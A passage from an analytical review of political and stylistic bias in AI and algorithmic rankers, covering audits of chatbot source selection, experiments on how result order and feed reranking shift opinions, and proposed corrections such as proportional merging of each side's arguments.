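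| Audit | What the system selected | Compared with | What the label describes | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pagan and colleagues | Ten posts out of 100 | The pool | The author | Left |
| Morosini and colleagues | Posts in X's "For You" | X's "Following" | The post | Right |
| Minici and colleagues | News articles | Google News | The outlet | GPT-4o-Mini and Claude right, Gemini slightly left |
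| Zhang and colleagues | Sources of answers | The centre of a rating scale | The outlet | Left, as in ordinary search |
| Damião and colleagues | Search results and answers | Polls, past votes and the press | The party or issue mentioned | Radical right in Europe, Republican issues on Google in the US |
| Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan | Arguments within an answer | A near-balanced list | The argument | Libertarian and mostly left |

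Differences between models explain only some of this, because GPT-4o Mini favoured left-leaning authors in the simulation and right-leaning outlets in the news audit. In the simulation it chose from a fixed pool, but in the news audit it chose from articles that a search tool had already selected, and that tool may have caused the rightward lean.

The studies also disagree partly because they use different baselines. A chatbot can be to the right of Google News but to the left of the scale's centre, so the methods of Minici and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues could give it opposite labels. Changing the baseline can also reverse the simulation's result. Left-leaning authors made up a larger share of the selections than of the pool, but right-leaning authors still had more of the selections, 39% to 27%, so the result would favour the right if the standard were equal space for each side.

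The audits also measure different things, so one answer can correctly be rated both right-leaning and left-leaning. A chatbot might answer a question about immigration by citing a conservative newspaper, mentioning a radical-right party three times and presenting mostly arguments against that party. The answer would count as right-leaning by its source and mentions, but left-leaning by its arguments.

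The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI rankers in general lean left or right. The most consistent result is the libertarian lean in written answers, which appeared in all eight models under three measures. But that result comes from a single list of points in English, which an expert wrote for debates, and from one way of asking the models. Experiments with readers are needed to measure how far any of these leanings changes their opinions.

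### What an outlet's label misses

Auditors can't read a million articles, so they label outlets and assume that an article in a left-leaning newspaper is probably left-leaning too. Rönnback and colleagues think this works for many sites, but not for YouTube, Facebook or X, where anyone can post. They therefore left out such platforms, although much of the argument about contested questions happens there.

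Even for newspapers, the outlet is a weak guide to an article's stance. Suppose 60% of articles on rent control in left-leaning papers support it, compared with 30% in right-leaning papers. A ranker that links equally to both groups and picks articles at random would show 45% supportive articles. If it moved ten percentage points of its links from right-leaning to left-leaning papers, that share would rise to only 48%. If it kept the mix of papers even but picked only supportive articles, the share would rise to 100%. An audit of outlets would detect the first change but miss the second.

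Some labels describe an outlet's audience instead of its content. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) used a national survey of readers' politics to label the sources that an Icelandic public information service cited. It could match only 153 references, to nine outlets, and 57% of those references went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, did not appear in any of the 287 answers. The omission might have a technical cause, but leaving out one large outlet with a broad audience can shift such an average a lot. An auditor also can't infer what an article about fishing quotas argued from the outlet's conservative readership.

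Site ratings are scarce outside a few languages. Rönnback and colleagues collected 1.5 million results in eight countries but could analyse only about 560,000, because the ratings they used covered only English, French and German sites. Damião and colleagues point out a different problem in the United States, where many widely trusted outlets carry a left-leaning label, so a ranker that prefers trusted sources may appear partisan. That explanation doesn't fit every case, since GPT-4o-Mini chose outlets that were both more accurate and further to the right than those in Google News.

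A small hand-labelled sample would fill much of the gap. For 40 contested questions with five links each, two people could read all 200 pages in about a week and record the stance of each page, the main reasons it gives and which of those reasons appear in the chatbot's answer. That would show whether a bias arose in the choice of sources or in the writing of the answer.

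## Measuring what the order does to readers

A ranking bias affects readers only if it changes what they read or what they think. Comparing people who happened to see different lists can't show this, because those people usually differ in other ways. A zookeeper and an animal-rights activist get different feeds, but the feeds didn't create their disagreement about zoos. Researchers therefore assign differently ordered lists at random, and most ask for opinions both before and after. The effect of a list is then the difference between two changes:

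effect = (after − before, with the biased list) − (after − before, with a balanced list)

Some researchers use a mock search engine, which lets them control every result. Others have volunteers install a browser extension that reorders their own social media feeds. The extension is more realistic, but researchers have to work with whatever posts the platform supplies.

### The search engine manipulation effect

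The best-known study, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015), used five experiments in the United States and India to argue that a biased ranking can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In one experiment, more than 2,000 Americans researched two candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom almost none of them knew. Everyone got the same 30 web pages, but some people's top results all favoured one candidate (Pacific Standard, *How Search Engine Rankings Affect Which Politicians People Vote For*). The number of people who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%, and only 8.6% of participants showed any sign of noticing the bias. Moving a page about the rival into third or fourth place made the bias harder to notice, and preferences still shifted.

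That percentage is easy to misread because it is relative to the candidate's initial support. If 100 out of 200 people prefer a candidate before the search and 137 do afterwards, the reported rise is 37%, but the candidate's share of the group has grown by 18.5 percentage points.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung examined the experiments for The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015). They had expected noise but found 60 comparisons that all went in the predicted direction. They accepted that the effect was real but objected to assuming it would be as large in elections. Participants gave opinions before and after reading what the researchers supplied, so they may have reported what they had just read. The lists were also far more slanted than real ones, since a reader had to reach the fourth or fifth page to find anything that strongly favoured the other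 candidate. The experiments couldn't establish Epstein's claim that repeated exposure in real life would have a larger effect.

He later used a model of the effect to estimate that Google's results had won 35,455 undecided voters for the Democrats in three California districts. Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) reported that the estimate was much disputed. It combines an effect found in artificial searches with a measure of slant based on which outlets appeared, not on what their articles argued.

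The laboratory result has been replicated. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election and got a rise of 39.0% (95% interval 34.2% to 43.9%). But fewer of the replications are independent than the literature suggests. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, cite 15 works as partial or full replications, and Epstein is an author of eight of them.

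Epstein and Li's own experiments are closer to the ranking of arguments, because they concern issues instead of candidates. In March 2016 they recruited 1,137 Americans without strong views on one of three questions and gave them up to 15 minutes with 30 real web pages. A third saw the pages ordered from most to least favourable to one side, a third saw the reverse, and a third saw the two sides alternate.

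| Question | People with a biased list | Chose the favoured side before | Chose it after | Reported rise | Rise in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is artificial intelligence useful or dangerous? | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Are people born gay or do they choose to be? | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

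The fracking results show why the balanced list is needed. On a scale from −5 (against) to 5 (for), people who saw this list, which alternated between the two sides, moved 0.73 points against fracking, presumably because the pages on that side were more convincing. People who saw the list against fracking moved 1.76 points against it, and those who saw the list in favour moved 0.70 points towards it. Relative to the shift with the balanced list, the list against fracking had an effect of 1.03 points and the list in favour 1.43. Without that comparison, the list against fracking would have looked more than twice as powerful as the list in favour.

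Epstein and Li didn't check whether the changes lasted beyond the session. Between 29% and 50% of people shown a biased list noticed the bias, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. The third question is largely factual.

### Order or reading

A biased list could change opinions in two ways. Readers might give more weight to the items at the top, which psychologists call an order effect. Or they might open only the first few results and so see more of one side, which is an exposure effect. Someone who reads all ten arguments about zoos can be subject only to the order effect. Epstein's lists could produce both effects, because the first page came almost entirely from one side.

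To separate them, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) used a single page with five results on each side and changed only the order. In the most biased version, all five results for one side came first. The 364 participants held mild views on one of five topics and had to spend at least two minutes with the results. Of these participants, 209 got the question of whether obesity is a disease, but only nine got the question of whether zoos should exist.

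Seven in ten participants changed their answer by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The average size of the change didn't depend significantly on how biased the order was, and a Bayesian analysis found the data 8.6 times as likely if order had no influence. Draws and colleagues concluded that order effects probably don't explain the search engine manipulation effect. (Epstein and Li nevertheless list the study among the replications.)

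Half the lists favoured each side, so the main test analysed how far readers moved and ignored the direction. It could therefore miss a real push towards the favoured side. Suppose that without bias, readers would move one point up or one point down equally often. A biased list that adds 0.3 points turns these moves into 1.3 up and 0.7 down, but the average size is still one point.

When the researchers looked at direction, they found signs that readers moved toward the side their list favoured. With the most biased order, people whose list favoured the supporting side became 0.50 points more supportive, and people whose list favoured the opposing side became 0.17 points less supportive. The difference of 0.67 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.2. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.01 suggests.

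The order seems to have changed opinions by changing which pages people opened. Supporting pages made up 74% of what the first group opened and 32% of what the second group opened. Across all participants, those who opened a larger share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, which side came first made no difference. This is the cleanest test of whether order matters apart from exposure, but with so few people it could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

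So the study is stronger evidence against one explanation of the effect than against the effect itself. Order seems to matter mainly because it determines what people open. If that is right, a fair balance within the first page may be enough, and metrics that discount each position separately are stricter than necessary. Draws and colleagues suggest counting in steps of ten results. But their participants clicked further down the page than people normally do, and on a phone the first screen may show only two results.

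### Reordering real feeds

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to reorder posts on X during people's ordinary use of the site. They published the work in *Science* in 2025, following a 2024 version titled *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. In one experiment, with 727 people, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for the treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts.

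After a week, people who saw less of this material rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group (95% interval, 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers estimate that average feelings in the United States take about three years to change this much. Anger and sadness also changed while people scrolled, but not in the survey afterwards. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, an outside psychologist said the effect on warmth might fade or build up over time. The early version of the study found no significant change in use of the platform. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

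A later, longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted average Republicans and average Democrats would both value. Two promoted constructive posts, one favoured posts that challenge political stereotypes, and one added news from credible sources.

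When pooled, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Only two had a significant effect individually: the one that added news, and the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Well-being, knowledge of the news and empathy for the other side didn't change. People spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X but reported slightly worse experiences.

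Months of reordering thus had about as much effect as one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. This is some evidence against Epstein's expectation that effects grow with repetition, although *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025), from his group, reports that they do. The comparison is rough because the two feed experiments changed different posts, and people in the longer one could still see unaltered feeds on their phones.

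Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured policy opinions as well as hostility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility between parties didn't change.

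Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. Users who were new to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. An auditor who turned off a biased ranker and saw no change in opinions could wrongly conclude that the bias had never affected them. The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed respond differently from those who keep the default. It remained after the two groups were matched on age, education and similar traits, but the groups may still differ in unmeasured ways.

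The experiment compared whole feeds rather than two orders of the same posts. The algorithm added posts from strangers, cut the share of posts from news outlets by more than half, and slightly raised the share of conservative posts. Any of these changes could have affected readers' opinions. The experiment also predates X's current ranker.

An eight-week experiment on Bluesky is less relevant to stance because its main outcomes were users' beliefs about how others behave and feel. It also asked for users' opinions on six contested issues, including abortion and gun ownership, but only as an exploratory measure. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) tested a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports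 that ranking by engagement amplified moralised and toxic political posts, and that the redesigned feed reduced this without spoiling people's experience.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | What it says about ordering arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epstein and Robertson | Order of 30 pages about candidates | Indirect, because the choice was between people |
| Epstein and Li | Order of 30 pages about an issue | Direct, with extreme lists |
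| Draws and colleagues | Order of ten results, five per side | Direct, and the only one with a balanced first page |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of hostile posts | None on stance, since either side can be hostile |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts, cross-party appeal, added news | Little, because it tested tone and choice of sources |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Indirect, because the posts differed too |
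| Brady and colleagues | Weight given to engagement and extreme users | Little, because it tested engagement |

None of these experiments used a language model to order arguments for and against a contested question. In the two direct tests, researchers arranged the lists by hand.

### When the reader gets an answer

AI search puts a written answer above the list of results or in place of it. In an experiment from before ChatGPT, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) put an answer box above biased search results, with the same slant as the results. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance among 421 people. People who saw the box opened 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't. If exposure drives the effect, a one-sided answer matters partly because readers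 check fewer of the sources that might contradict it.

Readers can also narrow the pool of arguments themselves. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao compared ordinary web search with conversational search based on a language model. People asked more one-sided questions in the conversational version, and a model that shared their opinion made this worse. Someone who asks a chatbot "Why are zoos cruel?" has largely chosen the arguments before any ranker runs. The chatbots in that study are long outdated, and neither experiment tested which argument an answer should put first. A new experiment could show people answers that differ only in the order of the same ten arguments about zoos, then record which links they open and whether their opinions change.

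### Warnings and stance labels

The 2017 replication also tested two kinds of warning. One group of 1,200 people saw no warning. A second saw a banner that said which candidate the ranking favoured, and a third saw the banner plus a label beside each result showing whom it favoured. (In both groups with a banner, people with an alternating list saw a version saying that the ranking didn't appear to favour either candidate.)

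| What people saw | Rise in support for the favoured candidate | Showed awareness of the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Banner and a label on each result | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The banner removed a little under half of the effect, and the banner with labels removed almost two thirds. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower results, especially from the sixteenth onwards, where the list switched sides. That fits the exposure explanation, because the labels helped them find results from the other side.

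Noticing the bias did not protect readers who had no warning. Support for the favored candidate rose by 67.9% among those who noticed and 36.8% among those who didn't. Those who noticed may have taken the slant as a sign that the candidate was better, or simply read more of the results. They weren't assigned to notice, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Epstein and colleagues say that only alternating the results eliminated the effect. This is nearly true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate.

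Warnings are probably less effective in practice than in the experiment. A banner that names the favoured candidate nearly tells participants what the experiment is about, and some may have resisted the list because they thought they should. The warnings were also always right, because human raters had scored all 30 pages. A platform would need a model to label stance, and a wrong label could send readers away from the side they were missing. General warnings seem to do little. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment on vaccination in which a notice about misleading information hardly affected people unless it came with clear facts. Nobody in the 2017 experiment saw labels without the banner, so the effect of stance labels alone is unknown.

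### How large a bias has to be

An audit might find that a ranker gives arguments for zoos five percentage points more of readers' attention than the chosen standard allows. Results from Draws and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect on opinion. Their most biased lists changed the share of supporting pages that people opened by 42 percentage points and moved their opinions by 0.67 points on the seven-point scale. If the effect is proportional, a five-point change in reading would move the average opinion by about 0.08 points. The uncertainty in the 0.67 figure alone gives a range of 0.02 to 0.14.

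Individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so an experiment would need around 4,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as 0.08 points. It is more practical to test a strong version of the ranker's bias on a few hundred people and estimate the effect of the actual bias from the result, stating the assumption that the effect is proportional to the bias.

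Whether 0.08 matters depends on how many people use the ranker and how close the decision is. Epstein and Robertson proposed a similar calculation to find the largest winning margin at which a biased ranking could decide an election. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided and a third of them consult the ranker. Across Epstein and Li's three questions, an extreme list raised support for the favoured side by about 12 percentage points. The same effect on those voters would raise the favoured candidate's share of the total vote by 0.4 points and change the gap between two candidates by 0.8. That could decide a very close election, but the estimate assumes that the laboratory effect lasts until polling day and that the ranker is as slanted as the extreme lists. A bias a tenth as strong would change the gap by less than 0.1 points.

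Auditors should set the threshold before they see the results, and should set it lower where one ranker serves most readers or where the effects last, as they may when a feed changes whom people follow. Some cases don't need an opinion survey. If an official reads only the first fifty of four thousand letters about a zoo ban, and the ranker has put most of the objections below that point, the people who wrote those objections go unheard even if the official's opinion never changes. In such cases, auditors should compare each side's share of the fifty letters with the share it should have had.

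## Correcting a biased ranker and checking the result

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt, but asking a model to be neutral does little. No wording removed the gap that Zahraei and colleagues measured, and in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a prompt that only asked for a ranking produced some of the most slanted results.

Instructions about how to judge work somewhat better. *Judging the Judges* gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. It scored their preference for the formatted version from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Making the model reason step by step cut the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a marking scheme and swapping the order of the answers, while keeping the step-by-step reasoning, raised the scores to 0.73 and 0.74. Two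 people who judged 30 of the pairs showed a weaker preference, choosing the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

### Changing what the ranker aims for

An instruction can also change the goal of the ranking. Amir Ghasemian and three colleagues tested this on YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, which first appeared in June 2026 and now includes newer models. They used viewing records of American adults from 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed those records and saved the 30 videos YouTube suggested after each one. The resulting 9,848 sessions, from 97 people, each had ten watched videos and 30 candidates, many of them political.

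GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 then reordered the candidates using short summaries. One prompt contained only an instruction to find a good match with what the person had been watching. The other added instructions to include legitimate views from across the political spectrum where possible and not to promote conspiratorial or extremist videos.

Each score below is the chance that a video of the stated kind ranks above a random video of any other kind, so 0.50 means no preference. The scores cover only right-leaning viewers because the data had too few left-leaning sessions for firm results.

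| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Match the viewer | Match the viewer, with limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar to what the person watched next | 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| On the viewer's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| On the viewer's political side | 0.50 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.13 to 0.24 lower than without limits |
| Conspiratorial or extremist | 0.48 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.43 |

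The limits pushed conspiratorial and extremist videos well below their positions in YouTube's ranking. With the limits in place, the new ranking kept roughly half of its gain in matching topics but less of its gain in similarity, and almost none of the similarity gain on GPT-4o-mini. The mix of political views in its top ten was no wider than in YouTube's, so the request for diversity only reversed the narrowing that personalisation had caused.

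Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that the limits make the ranking no worse than YouTube's. That holds for similarity and topic, which YouTube may not be aiming for. In 106 sessions, the video the person watched next was among the 30 candidates. YouTube's order scored 0.70 for that video, the plain matching prompt 0.72 and the prompt with limits 0.59. The sessions come from only 18 people, the margins of error are wide, and YouTube's own placement may have influenced what they watched. Still, the limits could worsen the ranking more than the main result suggests.

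In a further experiment, which is closer to ranking arguments, the researchers built artificial viewing histories on a single topic and gave the models candidate videos from both sides of it. Every model promoted videos that matched the history's political leaning, although the prompt never mentioned politics. A ranker told to match a zoo enthusiast's reading would probably favor pro-zoo arguments in the same way.

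Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the study measures exposure, not opinion. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the videos, and humans judged that 38% of those it flagged as conspiratorial or extremist were neither.

### Hiding the author

A platform can easily delete writers' names, jobs and countries before ranking and restore them for display. Evidence for doing so comes from Germani and Spitale, who had models rate the same statements with and without author labels. DeepSeek Reasoner gave 50% agreement to statements supporting Taiwan's independence with no author named, and 0% when the researchers told it that DeepSeek had written them.

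Hiding labels doesn't change the model's opinion of the content. On Taiwan, DeepSeek's agreement was 92% with its own unlabelled statements and 56% with Grok 2's. The writing can also reveal who the author is, which must have happened in some form when models favoured left-leaning authors from the text of their posts alone. Some labels are also useful for judging an argument. A vet who has treated captive tigers for twenty years can judge better than most people whether pacing is a sign of stress, and a ranker that isn't given her background may undervalue her argument.

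### Rewriting everything in one style

If a ranker favors formal prose, a developer can have a model rewrite every argument in the same plain style, rank the rewritten versions and show readers the originals. This takes one extra model run per text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested the idea on complaints by American bank customers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, regions, levels of education and social classes. Each model then decided, for its own rewrites, whether the customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money. A third system, Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, judged both sets of rewrites.

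Complaints written in a college-educated or higher-class style got slightly better remedies. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of each of 500 complaints in one plain, polite, chronological style before the decision. Rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, and the model still responded as strongly to changes in the facts. But the gaps were small to begin with. The education gap in monetary awards, for example, fell from 0.63 percentage points to 0.14.

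The same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps. For example, older writers' complaints had scored 0.015 points higher on its scale and now scored 0.012 lower. The rewrites kept traces of the original style, especially in vocabulary. Decisions on individual complaints did not become significantly more stable, presumably because a rewrite is just another arbitrary wording. Averaging over three standard styles made scores steadier but hardly changed who got money.

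Rewriting can alter facts as well. At least one of two checking models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised complaints, though both did so in only 0.2%. Arguments are riskier to rewrite than complaints, because their tone is often part of the case they make. A plain version of "That's no life" might lose the appeal to pity that makes it persuasive. A rewriting model can also shift a text's stance, as Gemma 3 did when it "improved" people's posts. Even a perfect rewrite would not reduce stance bias, because the text would still be an argument against zoos.

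### Ranking each side separately

A ranker that favours zoos can still put the objections to zoos in a sensible order. In the earlier notation, the bias term c(xᵢ − xⱼ) is zero whenever two arguments take the same side. So a developer can rank each side on its own and merge the two lists by a fixed rule:

1. Label the stance of every argument.
2. Rank the arguments within each side.
3. Set a target share p for each side.
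4. For each place, from the top down, work out p / (r + ½) for each side, where r is the number of places that side already has.
5. Give the place to the side with the higher result, and fill it with that side's best remaining argument. If the results tie, the argument with the better mark goes in. If a side runs out, the other takes the remaining places.

Step 4 is a rule for dividing seats in a parliament, known as Sainte-Laguë's method. *Frege's election method* (2026) gives it in this form. Here it is with the zoo pool, using the invented panel's marks and the pool's own shares of 80% and 20%:

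| Place | Result for zoos | Result against | Argument placed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.60 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 | breeding |
| 2 | 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 | 0.40 | research |
| 3 | 0.8 / 2.5 = 0.32 | 0.40 | *suffering* |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.2 / 1.5 = 0.13 | funding |
| 5 | 0.8 / 3.5 = 0.23 | 0.13 | education |

Adding 1 instead of ½ in step 4 gives D'Hondt's method, which slightly favours large parties, as *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) notes. Here it would move "suffering" down to fourth.

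Both methods count places, although higher places get more attention. To count attention instead, the developer gives each place to the side with the largest shortfall:

shortfall = p × (attention of all places so far, including this one) − attention the side already has

With attention falling as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the rules produce these lists:

| Target | What the rule counts | Top five | Attention for objections |
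| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool's shares | Places | breeding, research, *suffering*, funding, education | 15% |
| Pool's shares | Attention | breeding, *suffering*, research, funding, education | 22% |
| Equal shares | Places | breeding, *suffering*, research, *rights*, funding | 33% |
| Equal shares | Attention | breeding, *suffering*, *rights*, research, funding | 36% |
| Equal shares, an objection goes first | Attention | *suffering*, breeding, research, funding, *rights* | 53% |

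With equal shares, the two sides always tie for first place, and winning that tie is worth 16 points of attention in the last two rows. Giving first place to the argument with the higher mark would bring the ranker's bias back in the position that gets the most attention. Tossing a coin for each reader is safer. The objections' average share of attention would still be about 45%, because there are only two of them.

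### What the guaranteed places cost

Under equal shares, "rights" appears in every list although the panel ranked it seventh. It takes the place of "education", which the panel ranked fifth, and in one list it is above "research", which the panel ranked second. If every objection in the pool were bad, readers would still get bad objections. A minimum mark would prevent this, but if the biased ranker awards the marks, the minimum will mostly exclude the side it is biased against, so people would have to set and check the minimum.

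The stance labeller's errors now affect the list too. The labeller in the earlier example recognises 80% of objections and mistakes 10% of supporting texts for objections. In the zoo pool, it would find on average 1.6 of the two real objections and add 0.8 arguments that support zoos. A third of the texts in the objections' queue would then be on the wrong side, and the platform would present them as objections. Such errors do the most damage when one side has few texts, which is also when a developer is most likely to want this remedy.

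Fringe views can gain as well. Suppose one post in a pool of forty wants every zoo animal released into the nearest forest, and the labeller treats this as a third side. Equal shares would put it in the top three, while proportional shares would put it at about twentieth place. Some election designers limit this effect by making the first seat harder to win. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) describes how Sweden raised the first divisor from 1 to 1.4 in 1952 and later lowered it to 1.2. In step 4, this means dividing by 0.7 or 0.6 instead of 0.5 while a side has no places. At 0.7 the forest post drops to 29th, but "suffering" also slips from third to fourth in the zoo list. At 0.6 "suffering" stays third. According to the paper, Sweden had no mathematical reason for 1.4 and chose it for the political result it would give.

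### Constraints on the finished list

A gentler method changes the ranker's order only when it breaks a limit. Suppose objections must get at least 20% of the attention in the top five. The ranking by quality fails because it gives them 11%. Moving "suffering" from fourth place to second raises their share to 22% without removing any argument. Replacing "education" with "rights" in fifth place instead would raise it to only 19.7%.

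A constraint lowers quality less than a full merge does, and it changes nothing when the list is already within the limit. But it relies on the ranker's marks to compare arguments from opposite sides, so whatever stance bias the limit allows will remain. It also needs stance labels, which have the same errors. And a list can meet its quota with poor material. Ghasemian and colleagues point out that constraints on fixed attributes, such as genre or producer, can still let misleading political content through, because a video is often harmful in how it frames its subject.

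### Ranking by agreement across the divide

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a political divide like, or that show qualities thought to bring them together. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, promoting posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning significantly reduced hostility between parties only when the ranker also demoted insults and moral outrage. That version reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, but its effect did not differ significantly from that of the version without demotion. The ranker closest to the standard form of bridging, which favoured political posts with cross-party appeal, had no significant effect on hostility, and its users spent less time on X.

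Users' reported experience worsened most with the ranker that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. It did not drop significantly with the ranker that combined promotion and demotion.

A more basic drawback of bridging is that it doesn't always show readers each side's case on a contested question. Suppose 90% of zoo opponents and 15% of supporters like "rights", while 60% and 55% like a post asking for bigger enclosures. A ranker that scores each text by its approval on the less enthusiastic side gives "rights" 15 and the enclosure post 55. This may reduce hostility, but readers would see a proposal that most people accept and might never see the strongest principled objection. If a language model predicts the approval, its stereotypes of each side also affect the ranking.

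### Panels of models and retraining

Using several models multiplies the cost, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labelled. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

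The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. This comparison somewhat understates the value of a panel, since nobody knows the best judge in advance and the average member scored only 67.5%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

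These tasks had human majority answers to check against. On contested questions, a panel can average out one model's quirks but not a lean that all its members share. All eight models in the study of written answers leaned libertarian on social topics. Choosing members whose measured leans differ should help more than choosing members from different companies.

Fine-tuning changes the ranker itself. A developer could train it on pairs that a mixed panel rated equal, rewarding it for picking each side half the time. Training can shift a ranker's lean, as it did in the fine-tuned versions described earlier, but stopping at the right point is harder. *Judging the Judges* cites work in which better training data reduced bias in specialised judges, but warns that they may not handle subjects outside that data. A ranker trained on arguments about zoos and gun control might keep its old lean on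 caste quotas. It might also learn to choose at random when one argument is plainly better. Testing the result requires questions that weren't used in training, so this remedy needs the most new material.

### Letting readers set the feed

A platform can also let readers decide how posts are ranked. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that reorders posts from X's "For You" feed according to values, which it weights using a survey the reader fills in. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lets Bluesky users describe a feed in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules about what to include, then scores posts against those rules. The user sets the balance between relevance, recency and popularity, and can edit every stage.

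Fifteen people built 36 feeds with it over several weeks. Setting up a feed was quick, but keeping it good took effort. Four users made that effort and found it worthwhile. Five started with a satisfactory feed and made few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either abandoned it or built a different one.

Some readers used the control to narrow what they saw. One asked for trustworthy, neutral sources and added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Another said people are always creating echo chambers anyway, but that it felt bad to write the rules down. The first reader's feed is fair if fairness means leaving the choice to readers, but unfair by almost any other standard. The language model still scores the posts, so a reader who asks for "the best arguments on both sides" gets the ones the model rates highest. This remedy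 shifts the burden to readers, and most people will probably keep the default, so it still needs an audit.

### When writers find out

Authors respond to what a ranker rewards. If it favours citations, they will add citations, some of them invented, and if it favours chatbot prose, they will use a chatbot. Giving each viewpoint places in proportion to its share of the pool rewards whoever posts most. Giving each viewpoint the same number of places protects against flooding but encourages decoy viewpoints. For example, a zoo company could write a mild objection about ticket prices, polish it to suit the ranker, and take a place that would have gone to the "rights" viewpoint.

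Writers' adaptation to a ranker can also be useful. Stray and colleagues expect that if whole platforms promoted constructive posts, journalists and politicians would write more of them, so the benefits might exceed those in the experiment. They couldn't test this because their browser extension changed what some readers saw, but not what writers gained from posting. Any trial on a small group has the same limit, so a correction that works in testing may weaken or improve once writers know about it.

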